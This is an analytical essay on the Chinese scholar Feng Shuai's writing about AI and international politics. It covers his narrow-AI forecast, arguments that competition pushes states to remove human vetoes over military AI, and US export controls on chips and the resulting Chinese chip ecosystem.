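# Feng Shuai on US–China Competition in Artificial Intelligence

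## Feng Shuai's work and his account of AI in world politics

Feng Shuai is a Chinese scholar of international relations at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS), a government-affiliated think tank. Since 2018 he has written about how artificial intelligence (AI) changes the balance of power between states. His subject bears directly on the rivalry between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, which compete over chips, equipment, investment and supply chains. He began publishing on AI several years before chatbots made it widely discussed, so readers can now check the theory in his early papers against what happened.

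Feng comes from Holingol in Inner Mongolia and has a doctorate from East China Normal University, according to SIIS's profile page *Feng Shuai*. He has published three monographs. The page lists his main interests as the theory of AI and international relations, Russia and Eurasia, and security in China's neighbourhood, but does not list the United States. Feng was an assistant fellow when he wrote his main English-language article on AI. By October 2023 he was assistant to the director of SIIS's Institute for International Strategic and Security Studies, according to the author notes in Lu, Tian and colleagues' *Constructing International Rules for the Development of AI* (2023), a Chinese-language SIIS report. He is now the institute's deputy director. He is also secretary-general of SIIS's centre for international cyberspace governance, a post that Lu Chuanying held in 2023.

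SIIS dates from 1960 and, according to its *Introduction*, was one of China's earliest government-affiliated think tanks for international studies. The foreign ministry accredits it as a policy adviser. It runs a cyberspace governance centre jointly with the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Communist Party body that oversees internet policy. This appears to be the centre where Feng is secretary-general. Yan Wei, a *Beijing Review* reporter who interviewed the president of SIIS around its fiftieth anniversary, wrote that it began as a small, secretive institute whose only job was to supply the government with information.

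That closeness to government is a good reason to read Feng, but it would be a mistake to treat the papers as official policy. SIIS states in the English edition of the 2023 report that the views are the authors' own. Feng's current research on global AI governance and China's part in it does have state funding, though, from the National Social Science Foundation.

Feng's main writings on AI are these:

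- 2018: an article in the Chinese journal *Foreign Affairs Review* on international relations in the age of AI, which forecast a changing and unequal world.
- 2018: a paper with Zhou Yiqi, also of SIIS, on two stages through which AI changes the strategic behaviour of states.
- Undated, apparently about 2018: Feng, in *Advances in AI Technology and Evolution of the International System*, an English article with the fullest statement of the framework discussed below.
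- 2023: Lu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *International Rules of Artificial Intelligence*, the English edition of the SIIS report, with Feng and Zhou among its seven authors.
- 2024: an article with Xue Shikun and Ma Yiruo on the different routes that governments take in governing AI.
- 2026: Feng and Zhang (2026), an article with Zhang Tianyu on the part that international organisations play in AI governance.
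- 2026: Feng (2026), in *Global AI Governance Is Being Disrupted by Rapid Technological Iteration*, a one-paragraph summary of remarks at the Shanghai Forum, a conference at Fudan University.

Feng's early work is about states and great powers in general. The English article mentions the United States once, as the source of a technology forecast, and China only in the closing section on national strategy. Feng later wrote about the two countries more directly. In the 2024 article, Feng, Xue and Ma spend several pages on American AI policy, which they describe as an effort to keep hegemony in AI, and they class China among the countries that put development first. Feng's 2026 remarks cover the rivalry in a couple of sentences. But the 2024 article is about how governments govern AI, so anyone who applies the early framework to the United States and China is still doing something that Feng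 mostly did not do when he set it out.

### Narrow AI, general AI and a forecast

Feng divides the development of AI into three stages. Narrow AI has expertise only in particular domains. It improves with practice, but engineers have to develop a separate product for each domain. General AI would match human intelligence and solve problems of every kind. Feng expects it to pass the Turing test by conversing so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person, and to replace people in most routine jobs. Superintelligence is a hypothetical agent that far surpasses the best human minds in everything from scientific creativity to social skill. Feng thinks that for now only philosophy can address it.

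The framework assumes that the narrow stage will last a long time. Feng bases this on the limits of deep learning, the method behind the rapid progress of AI since about 2010, which trains many-layered networks to find patterns in data. Deep learning does well at tasks with clear goals and plenty of data, but the system is a "black box" because a model's designer does not know which patterns it has found. Feng therefore concludes that general AI is very unlikely to emerge within the field's existing theoretical framework. Feng also cites a projection by the US National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, that general AI was several decades away.

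The argument that AI is narrow because neural networks are black boxes is weak. Whether people can inspect a network's workings has no obvious bearing on how many kinds of problem it can solve. The point about clear goals and rich data is better, since it gives a reason to expect progress one field at a time, which is roughly how progress looked around 2018.

### How a technical lead becomes inequality between states

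Feng follows the effects of narrow AI through three levels: particular fields of state activity (the "sectoral" level), the domestic economy and government (the "institutional" level), and the international system.

At the sectoral level, Feng chooses strategic decision-making and military affairs because both have fairly clear targets and rich data. Feng treats dealings between states as a game of incomplete information, in which each side must guess the other's capability, intentions and determination. An AI system could attach probabilities to risks, learn an opponent's habits over repeated encounters and propose options that people would not think of, and it would be unaffected by fatigue or anger. States without such help would be at an "absolute disadvantage". Feng argues that armies face the same problem, because once one side has systems that process battlefield information faster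 and pursue several actions at once, the weaker side can no longer make up the difference with clever tactics. Feng adds that AI may lower the threshold for going to war.

Other Chinese scholars of the time expected less upheaval in the military balance. Huang Zhong (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations in the Next Decade*, predicted a new arms race and a greater Western willingness to wage war on small and medium-sized countries, but no fundamental change in relative military strength for the time being. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), in *The Influence of AI Technology on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance*, were more reassuring. They described AI as a tool that processes data by explicit rules. In their account, it makes fighting units more capable and unmanned units cheaper, lets forces operate as decentralised networks and speeds up the cycle of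 observing, deciding and acting. They concluded that these effects strengthen the conventional deterrence of great powers and leave nuclear stability unchanged, which helps preserve a fragile balance among those powers.

Feng's disagreement with Jia and Wang is smaller than it looks, because he compares states that have military AI with states that lack it, while they compare great powers with one another. Both accounts could be right, in which case the United States and China would stay roughly level while their lead over other states grew. Feng's account of the sectoral level gives no reason to expect either country to overwhelm the other, unless one falls badly behind in the technology.

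At the institutional level, Feng starts with jobs. He takes the core logic of the AI industry to be replacing human labour with machines, so the resulting unemployment is structural and an economic upturn does not bring the jobs back. In his account, most of the new wealth goes to the owners of capital, while people with low incomes and less education do worst. He also expected a huge gap between AI-related and traditional industries within five to ten years, which means by 2028 at the latest, counting from 2018.

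Economic change then shifts political power inside each country. AI needs large, long-term investment, so big multinational companies come to hold the main data resources and the most advanced systems. They can influence what the public sees through algorithms that outsiders cannot inspect, and Feng expects governments to gradually share some traditional powers over finance and information with them. Leading AI scientists also gain influence because few people can do their work. Feng pictures the result as a pyramid of political, capital and technological power. The state keeps security, taxation, social management and the monopoly on legitimate force. Companies take over the supply of some public goods, such as data and economic information, and scientists provide basic standards and moral influence.

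Feng expects this arrangement to extend beyond national borders to the international system. Companies and the scientific community would gain legal standing as international actors, though states would remain the most important. States would continue to compete for power and interests. Companies would compete peacefully, since they have no legal right to use force, and the largest would supply public goods to smaller countries and bargain with them over other matters. Scientists would help build global consensus. More unusually, Feng predicts that states and companies will quarrel over where their powers end but agree on the need to break the scientists' monopoly on technical authority. The article offers little evidence for this prediction, and Feng grants that there is no historical experience of dealing with such a monopoly.

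Feng's prediction of inequality between states draws on all three levels. He expects a few countries to monopolise AI in its early years and earn enormous benefits from it, while capital and talent move towards them. Labour will lose value, and developing countries will have only a limited period in which to modernise. Taking the strategic and military advantages into account as well, he concludes that humanity will enter "an era of growing inequalities". The limited period is the least developed part of his argument, as he does not explain how long it lasts or what ends it. This omission matters because a lead that others can copy within a few years would not produce lasting inequality.

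Feng sees danger in this future but, in the same article, also calls the AI revolution an invaluable opportunity for China. Feng places China at the technological frontier and expects it to take an important position in the new system.

Worry about inequality in AI is now common in China. Yao Xu of Fudan University told Feng Zihan in the interview *Prof. YAO Xu on Global AI Shifts and China's Strategic Role* (2025) that countries had a few years to prevent "permanent divergence" as the dominance of the United States and China solidified. *Inequality in Artificial Intelligence Amidst Great Power Rivalry*, a Chinese journal article, lists concentrated data and unequal opportunities for development among the present problems. President Xi Jinping gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister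 Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026). In the text People's Daily (2026) printed, Xi asked how everyone can benefit from AI when the gap keeps widening.

The concerns about the gap between the two AI leaders and other countries come from informed people, but none of their statements measures it. Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) reported testimony on both sides from the session where Feng spoke on 25 April 2026, in its *Shanghai Forum 2026 Sub-Forum on "Global AI Governance"* (2026). Raul Salgado Espinoza, a professor of international relations, said that Latin America lacks autonomy in AI governance because it has so little research capacity and investment. Fahmi Islami, a consultant, described extreme shortages of infrastructure and local talent in Indonesia. But Kim Yongjune of Sungkyunkwan University presented South Korea's plan to rank third in the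 world in AI and its work helping Laos build AI systems. If that plan succeeds, the hierarchy will have more levels than just two leaders and the rest.

In *AI Is Reshaping International Politics Through National Power Competition*, another speaker, Mo Shengkai (2026), offered a four-part scheme that overlaps with Feng's on national power, warfare and global order. Unlike Feng in his early article, Mo names China and the United States as the leading AI powers. Mo also separately discusses "cognitive security", meaning the danger from deepfakes and other fabricated information. Feng touches on this only when discussing the companies' influence over what people see.

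### What depends on the narrow-AI premise

By late 2026 the premise looks wrong, at least about breadth. A single general-purpose model can do software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, prove theorems that had been open for decades and discuss almost any subject. These models are built on deep learning, which Feng thought very unlikely to produce general AI, and they are still largely black boxes. They have not replaced people in most routine jobs, so general AI in Feng's full sense has arguably not arrived. But the stage in which every domain needed its own product ended much sooner than the forecast of several decades implied.

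Feng's language has also changed. In the 2026 remarks, Feng said humanity is entering "the era of AI agents", systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Feng described breakthroughs by agents with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that had spread from the digital world into robotics, autonomous driving and health care. The published summary does not mention general AI or the old forecast, so it is unclear whether Feng would still call these systems narrow.

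Parts of the framework depend heavily on the premise. Feng singled out strategy and warfare because they have clear goals and rich data, but general models are also useful where goals are vague, so the sectoral level should now cover far more of what governments do. The pyramid is also weakened. Its scientists are powerful because they are few and irreplaceable, which becomes less true as AI does more of the research. Feng also allowed for "a long period of adaptation" in which states, companies and scientists would settle the boundaries between them, but technology that moves this fast may not leave enough time for that.

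The economic argument holds up better for general AI. Machines that can replace labour in many fields should displace more people than narrow ones, and Feng's definition of general AI already includes the loss of most routine jobs. Large companies are powerful because research is expensive and they control data, and both factors matter at least as much for general models.

The failure of the premise could either widen or narrow inequality between states. With narrow AI, a country could lead in one field and trail in another, but a lead in general models carries over into many fields at once, so the gap could widen faster than Feng expected. But a poorer country that obtains one good general model also gains in many fields, without developing a product for each, and Xi's keynote called for open-source sharing. Which effect is larger depends mostly on who can obtain the models and the computing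 power to run them, and Feng's early framework has very little on that.

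## Why competition could lead states to hand decisions to AI

If more countries obtain good AI systems, the gap between states may narrow. But Feng and Zhou Yiqi, again writing about states in general, argued in their 2018 paper that the spread of AI also brings a danger, because rivals that all have it will be tempted to let it make decisions for them.

### From advice to decision

Feng and Zhou divide strategy into four parts: assessing the situation, deciding what to do, mobilising the means and executing the plan. A government can use AI in all four, but it gives up much more control in some than in others. An official who uses a machine to estimate a rival's intentions or coordinate an operation can still call the operation off, but may not be able to once the machine makes the decision.

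In the first stage, which Feng and Zhou call the first-mover mode, only a few states have the technology. They use AI to assess and execute strategy, while humans still make the decisions. These states presumably feel little pressure to hand decisions to AI, since their rivals don't use it at all.

The next stage, data–algorithm competition, begins once the technology has spread to all the rivals. Having AI is then no longer an advantage in itself, and speed matters more. Because human approval takes time, the weaker side puts efficiency first and lets its system decide, and the others follow to keep up. By the end, the human veto, a person's power to stop what the machine has chosen, has largely disappeared.

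Governments may hand decisions to AI more readily if they share Feng's view that a machine free of fatigue and anger is also objective. That view seems too generous, since a system trained on records of past crises can pick up the errors and prejudices in those records. Feng also expects AI to devise military strategies too complex for people to understand. Such strategies might seem advantageous, but people could have trouble recognizing a wrong one.

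Feng and Zhou call this second problem black-box risk, meaning that people cannot explain or correct the strategy an AI system chooses. The risk is greatest once humans have lost their veto, but it starts earlier. If a machine's plans are valuable because no human would have thought of them, an official has no good way to tell an excellent plan from a mistaken one, so approving or refusing it is guesswork.

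Their other concern, gap risk, is that the inequality Feng expects between a few large states and the rest becomes impossible to close. This is hard to reconcile with data–algorithm competition, which requires the technology to spread. Both can happen only if the technology spreads among the large states but little further. The leading powers would then be under pressure to hand decisions to AI, and everyone else would live with the results.

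### Can a rational state refuse?

Feng and Zhou treat handing decisions to AI as something no rational state can refuse. They are right only if the gain from speed outweighs the harm from accidents. The following example illustrates this, though neither it nor its numbers come from Feng and Zhou.

Two equally matched states each choose whether to keep the human veto. A state that removes it gains 3 by acting faster, and its rival loses 3. Each removal also adds an expected loss from accidents to both states, because a war that a machine starts by mistake hurts both. This expected loss already accounts for how unlikely such a war is.

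| Accident cost per removal | Both keep the veto | Only one removes it | Both remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 each | 1 for the remover, −5 for the rival | −4 each |
| 4 | 0 each | −1 for the remover, −7 for the rival | −8 each |

Suppose the accident cost is 2. If the rival keeps its veto, a state gets 1 by removing its own and 0 by keeping it. If the rival removes its veto, the state gets −4 by removing its own and −5 by keeping it. Each state does better by removing its veto whatever the rival does, so both end up with −4, although both would have gotten 0 if they had kept their vetoes. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the accident cost is 4, a state that removes its veto gets −1 instead of 0 when the rival keeps its own, and −8 instead of −7 when the rival removes it. Each state therefore keeps its veto, even without an agreement.

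Removal changes a state's own result by 3 minus the accident cost. Feng and Zhou's argument therefore holds only if the accident cost is below the competitive gain, and "no rational state can refuse" is too strong as a claim about all strategy. The claim is plausible for a ship defending itself against incoming missiles, where seconds matter and a mistaken shot usually does limited damage. It is much less plausible for launching nuclear weapons, because a country whose nuclear forces can survive an attack gains little by deciding faster, and an accident could destroy it.

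However, governments act on their estimate of the accident cost, which black-box risk makes unreliable. If the true cost is 4 but both governments believe it is 2, both remove the veto and end at −8. Safer machines can also leave both states worse off. Cutting the true cost from 4 to 2 makes removal worth the risk, so both states remove the veto and fall from 0 to −4. The loss from mutual removal becomes small only when accidents are rare or mild enough to keep the accident cost very low.

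The step where "the others follow" also assumes that a rival's speed makes a state's own slowness more harmful. In the example, a state's gain from removing its veto is the same whatever its rival does. Suppose the weaker state would gain 5 from speed, the stronger one would gain 3, and the harm from accidents is 4. The weaker state removes its veto, which leaves the stronger one worse off, but the stronger one still does better by keeping its own. The assumption is likely to hold in air combat, where a pilot who could match another pilot may be helpless against a machine, but it is doubtful in a diplomatic crisis that lasts for weeks.

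Real rivals can also watch each other and respond over many rounds, while the states in the example choose once. At an accident cost of 2, a state that quietly removes its veto gains 1 each round until its rival notices and does the same, and then both lose 4 in every later round. If the rival notices after one round, removing the veto leaves the first state worse off overall, provided it values the next round at more than a fifth of the present one. If the rival never notices, nothing deters the first state. So restraint is possible even where Feng and Zhou's condition holds, but it depends heavily on whether each side can see what the other has done.

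### American policy or the structure of competition

Feng and Zhou blame the structure of competition, in which any state might behave this way. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao, two other scholars in Shanghai, blame the United States. In their Chinese-language article *The Impact of US AI-Enabled Armaments on China–US Strategic Stability* (2025), they argue that the country is bringing AI into its armed forces, and letting it spread from conventional into nuclear systems, to keep its military superiority and hegemony.

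China has a policy of not using nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on being able to strike back after an attack. Ding and Jiang fear that AI could help American forces find and destroy Chinese missile bases and submarines, and help American defences stop any missiles that survived. A first strike would then look more attractive to the United States. If Ding and Jiang are right, speed would become more valuable to both sides in nuclear weapons, the field where it ought to matter least, and the example's reassuring answer about them would be less secure.

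Ding and Jiang also explain how commanders could lose control of decisions that they formally keep. The United States requires a "human in the loop", a person who must confirm any decision to use nuclear weapons. But commanders in a nuclear crisis would have very little time and a great deal of information to consider, and a slow decision could be disastrous. Ding and Jiang cite a Carnegie Mellon University team that, with support from the American military, had cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. This figure comes from a 2020 trade magazine article and is evidence of what a system can do, not that commanders rely on it.

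The other half of Ding and Jiang's explanation is that people trust machines too much. Operators accept outputs without checking them and assume that a new system has kept the old one's safeguards. People also tolerate betrayal by a machine more readily than by another person. Their main example is Lavender, a system Israel used to identify suspected targets in Gaza. According to the report they cite, its operators felt they contributed little beyond a stamp of approval.

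Officers can go on approving an AI system's recommendations until their approval means very little. This is probably a more realistic route to the outcome that Feng and Zhou feared than a government deliberately removing the veto. The two-state example is therefore too simple, because nobody has to calculate that removing the veto would be an advantage. Ding and Jiang list several reasons such a system might then misread a crisis. There is little data on nuclear crises to train it with, some bases house both conventional and nuclear weapons, and an enemy can feed it false radar signals. Its developers may also have built in the assumption that the other country is hostile.

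Chinese commanders would be as short of time as American ones and could trust their machines just as much. Ding and Jiang nevertheless present China's military build-up as something forced on it. They point to mobile intercontinental missiles, hypersonic weapons, drones and electronic warfare, and they recommend that China improve its capability for AI-enabled combat. They expect AI in China's early-warning and command systems to allow more time for decisions and reduce misjudgement. They accept that AI could make American nuclear command more reliable too, yet they treat American progress as a threat to stability, and an American analyst could make the same argument about China.

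The disagreement over blame leads to different remedies. If American policy is the cause, American restraint should slow the race. But if Feng and Zhou are right, restraint by one country would not last, because a rival under pressure would still have reason to move first. China's response to American weapons fits both accounts. Ding and Jiang describe China's armaments as inferior to America's, and Feng and Zhou expect the weaker side to give up human control first. Together, these claims imply that China would give up human control before the United States. Ding and Jiang do not draw that conclusion, and they want China to promote strict human control over nuclear systems.

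Other Chinese analysts are closer to Feng and Zhou. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, writes that both countries fear falling behind and neither is willing to look weak, so each country's new deployments lead the other to spend more. Qi, who teaches at Peking University, thinks this is worse than a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures make another feel less safe. In Qi's view, both countries want to use AI to change the balance in their favour as well as to protect what they have. If so, better assurances of defensive intent would help less than one might hope.

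In *Escaping the Trap*, Cai Cuihong and Zhang Luyao (2024) leave more room for choice. They say that AI changes the traditional arms race by speeding up the transfer of information and altering calculations of cost and benefit. They also describe a clash of perceptions in which American defence policy treats China as a strategic competitor, while China sees American AI weapons as a means of containing it. They warn of five traps that reinforce one another, but think the two countries can avoid them by changing their usual tactics, a possibility that Feng and Zhou's argument, taken literally, rules out.

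Ding and Jiang add most to the case for pessimism in their discussion of verification. Inspectors of nuclear arsenals can look for missile silos, test sites and nuclear material. Military AI is largely software, which a state can run on ordinary computing facilities and change quickly. Even inspectors with full access might not understand what a model does. A human veto is even harder to inspect, because a rival would have to know how a command system behaves in wartime. These difficulties undermine the hope that repeated dealings will keep both sides honest.

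### Cheaper wars and the arms race

Feng also makes an argument about unmanned weapons that would apply even if humans kept every decision. In the English article, Feng observes that the economic cost of war and domestic anger over casualties now deter governments from fighting. AI reduces both. An army trains human soldiers one at a time, but it can train one combat system and copy the result to every weapon of the same type, so losing some of the weapons matters less. When machines do the fighting, fewer of a country's own soldiers die, so its leaders run less political risk.

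Feng concludes that big countries will restrain themselves less and act more aggressively, and that this will feed a technological arms race between them. The claim that they will become more aggressive is convincing mainly for wars against weak opponents. Feng writes that unmanned weapons could bring casualties close to zero, but that can only be true for a side whose people are out of the enemy's reach. In a war between the United States and China, each country could strike the other's ships, bases and cities, and both have nuclear weapons, so using drones would not keep casualties low.

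The arms race is the more relevant concern for the United States and China. A state can worry that its rival is able to produce capable weapons quickly and replace them easily, even if it does not want a war. Commanders may also have more unmanned weapons to direct at once than people can manage, which adds to the pressure on human control that Feng and Zhou described.

### Human control in 2024 and 2026

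In the Shanghai Forum remarks of April 2026, Feng said that militaries had already integrated large language models into operational command systems and greatly shortened the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Feng added that drone swarms and robotic dogs had been used in combat. The published summary does not name the militaries.

These developments fit the 2018 argument's prediction that competition would reward speed, but they only partly support the rest of the argument. It predicts that AI would choose targets, and Feng does not say whether a language model in a command system does this or summarises reports for an officer who does.

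The best-known evidence against the argument comes from the two governments. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before. According to the readout, the presidents also called for prudence in developing military AI.

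It is a weak counterexample, though. Sullivan also said that the agreement did not come from a worry that either country was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). Neither side gave up anything it was known to want. An accident would also do the most harm in a nuclear launch, so two self-interested states should keep the veto there even without a promise. The statement counts against the claim that states can never refuse, but it is little evidence of what they would do in conventional war, where the temptation is greater.

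A broader commitment followed in November 2026. After President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, reported that AI was not to act autonomously in "major military actions". The commitment also covers conventional operations, so it is a better test of Feng and Zhou's argument. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. The word "major" could also exclude many of the quick, small engagements in which armies have most reason to remove the veto.

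Control can also be lost gradually, as Ding and Jiang describe, even if a promise of human involvement is kept, because a person with 20 seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is still involved. In nuclear strategy, Qi argues, AI is entering large systems of people and machines at many points, so keeping it away from the launch button does not deal with most of its influence. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, regards the 2024 statement as a clear red line but thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. Sun, of Tsinghua University, suggests examining such systems one decision at a time to find the particular risks, which would be more informative than asking whether there is a human somewhere in the process.

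Each country has also adopted some restraint without waiting for the other. Qi cites an American defence directive that requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and requires senior officials to review some of them before development and again before deployment. China's official position is that military AI should remain under human control. Both policies are hard to reconcile with the idea that a rational state must always choose speed, although the word "appropriate" lets the Pentagon decide how much judgment is enough.

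Feng and Zhou's argument implies that competition between the United States and China would affect the Shenzhen agreement once one side believed that waiting for human approval was making it lose a war. The two countries have not yet been in that position. Bessent, by contrast, said that competition would not affect the agreement.

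## Export controls and the split into two technology systems

Feng wrote almost nothing about chips in the early work, although military AI needs them as much as other AI does. The English article ends with a list of China's advantages in AI. Chinese investors had already put a lot of money into research, and the country had a large pool of talent. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu could fund research and hire from all over the world. China's internet users, who numbered more than 750 million in 2017, supplied training data and a large market for the results. Feng gave even more weight to the state's industrial planning, and cited the national AI plans issued since 2016. Feng mentioned computing power in the article only as one of the advances behind the AI boom, and expected China to "strengthen weak links in development" but did not name them.

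Some parts of the list have held up better than others. Private investors put about 23 times as much money into AI in the United States as in China in 2025, according to Stanford figures that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University cites in Guancha.cn's August interview *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). The figure leaves out Chinese government funds, so the gap in total investment is presumably smaller, but capital no longer looks like a Chinese advantage. Cai adds that Chinese institutions have trouble sharing specialist data and that high-end talent takes a long time to build up, but calls advanced chips the "most conspicuous bottleneck".

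### How chips became the contested input

Cai describes three stages in American policy. In Donald Trump's first term, the government focused on who might obtain a technology, and restricted particular companies and transactions. The Biden administration focused on what limited China's AI capability, and tried to control every step in producing it. In Trump's second term, the United States also wants other countries to adopt American chips, models and standards. All three administrations have regarded China as the main competitor in AI.

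These were the main measures:

- 2019: The United States put Huawei on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. Other measures in Trump's first term stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making Huawei's chips. They also kept extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, out of China, according to Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a House committee.
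- October 2022: The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China as a whole.
- October 2023: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened those limits. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, gave its aim as keeping China from modernising its military in threatening ways.
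- 2024: The administration added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, along with more equipment and software.
- April 2025: The second Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits. It allowed them again three months later, according to Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.
- January 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way to sales of the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip.
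- November 2026: The bureau restricted chip sales to data centres in other countries that might serve Chinese companies.

By late 2026 American policy was looser on direct sales and tighter on indirect access. The January rule had the bureau review each application to sell H200 chips to China instead of presuming it would refuse. Under the rule, a seller may ship at most half as many units to China as to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses them remotely.

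The November rule addresses the rental of advanced chips. Exporters have needed a licence since 2023 to sell these chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). But Chinese companies could still rent time on chips owned by others abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* (2026). The new rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get licences, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps another rule on hold until 10 January 2027,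 which would apply Entity List controls to listed companies' affiliates.

### Feng's claim about parallel ecosystems

In one sentence at the Shanghai Forum in April 2026, Feng said that the United States uses export controls and entity lists "to impose blockades", that China is accelerating work on its own chips and "domestic model adaptation", and that the two sides are forming "parallel technology ecosystems". The published summary lists these developments without saying that one causes another. The natural reading, though, is that the controls cut off supply, so China speeds up its own chips and adapts its models to run on them, which results in two separate systems of chips, software and suppliers. In the summary, Feng does not predict that the controls will fail, name a country that gains from the split or estimate how complete it will be.

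Yan Liang, a professor at Willamette University in Oregon, predicted a split into "parallel systems" in CGTN's *U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), almost a year before Feng's remarks.

### Both governments are holding back chips

The word "blockades" fits the most advanced American-controlled technology. China still cannot buy EUV machines, and the January rule kept the presumption of denial for chips more powerful than the H200. The word fits the H200 less well. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia has since stopped shipping them and has not explained why. But Beijing had already restricted imports to depend less on American technology, and because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, around 600,000 H200s were in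 storage in Hong Kong.

Huawei is expected to produce 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, according to Chan's testimony. Industry analysts consider the Ascend 950 series roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The stored chips would therefore equal about four-fifths of a year's production of Huawei's leading chip, at a time when demand in China exceeds supply. American controls gave China a strong reason to avoid American chips, but by late 2026 the Chinese government was also choosing to keep them out.

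### Chinese chips are gaining share but remain scarce

Chinese chipmakers have gained market share, though estimates differ on how much. Chan cites the research firm IDC, which found that domestic chips made up nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025 and that Huawei sold about half of them. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90% of the market. The brokerage Bernstein estimated Huawei's share alone at about 40% in 2025, roughly twice what IDC's figures imply. It expected Huawei's share to rise to about 50% in 2026 and Nvidia's to fall from about 40% to 8%, ABC News reported.

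A large market share does not mean that China has enough chips. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months. But the system that links these chips will hold 4,096 of them, not the 15,488 Huawei had planned, according to the Taiwanese news report *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水* (SETN, 2026). Experts blamed limited production capacity and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, admitted that the company could not meet even Chinese demand.

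Much of the trouble is in manufacturing. Without EUV machines, Chinese factories have to print fine circuits in several passes on older equipment, which ruins more chips and makes the rest more expensive. Chan mentions a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen but thinks commercial use is probably years away. Chan also expects individual Chinese chips to stay significantly behind Nvidia's newest ones. Huawei makes up some of the difference by connecting large numbers of chips, which uses more electricity.

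It is harder to tell how much of the progress is due to the controls. China has been building a chip industry for decades, and in 2014 it set out to lead in every major part of the industry by 2030. Chan nevertheless thinks the American measures greatly sped up the progress. This seems right, since Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy Huawei's chips while they could freely buy better ones from Nvidia.

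Di Dongsheng of Renmin University is more confident. Di argued in *China's AI Strategy* in September 2025 that badly designed sanctions had led China to create an entire alternative supply chain. Di called the contest over chips a stalemate, citing China's rejection of the weakened chips Nvidia had made for it, and thought China would probably counterattack within five years. But a government can refuse imports before it can replace them, and Huawei's shortages a year later suggest that China did this.

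Cai is more cautious, telling Guancha.cn that American pressure can strengthen Chinese AI but will not do so automatically. Cai expects higher costs in the short term, more domestic substitution in the medium term, and a possible leap in capability only after a long process. If Chinese companies duplicate one another's work or produce inferior substitutes, the pressure could make the gap permanent.

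Less evidence is available on the adaptation of models. Chan reports that Chinese AI companies are working with Huawei and another chipmaker, Cambricon, to build a development process that excludes American technology. Yet Huawei has made the Ascend 950PR more compatible with CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, so that Chinese developers can switch more easily. For now, the Chinese system is easier to adopt because it partly follows an American standard.

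### Models still cross the border

Models have not separated to the same extent. Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China investigated how American companies use these models, and the two Republican chairs published the results on 20 November. They found that businesses choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. In their view, no American open-weight model offers the same combination.

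Airbnb's customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen help handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Another version summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one particular model could take six months. These companies are not a representative sample, and the chairs concede that much of the use is hard to track. Because the models are free, spending figures are a poor measure of how widely they are used.

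Capability also moves from American models to Chinese ones through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The chairs cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. Chan accepts that such campaigns are serious but does not think they fully explain China's progress, because Chinese researchers have published innovations of their own. In developing models, companies in each country still learn from or build on the other's work.

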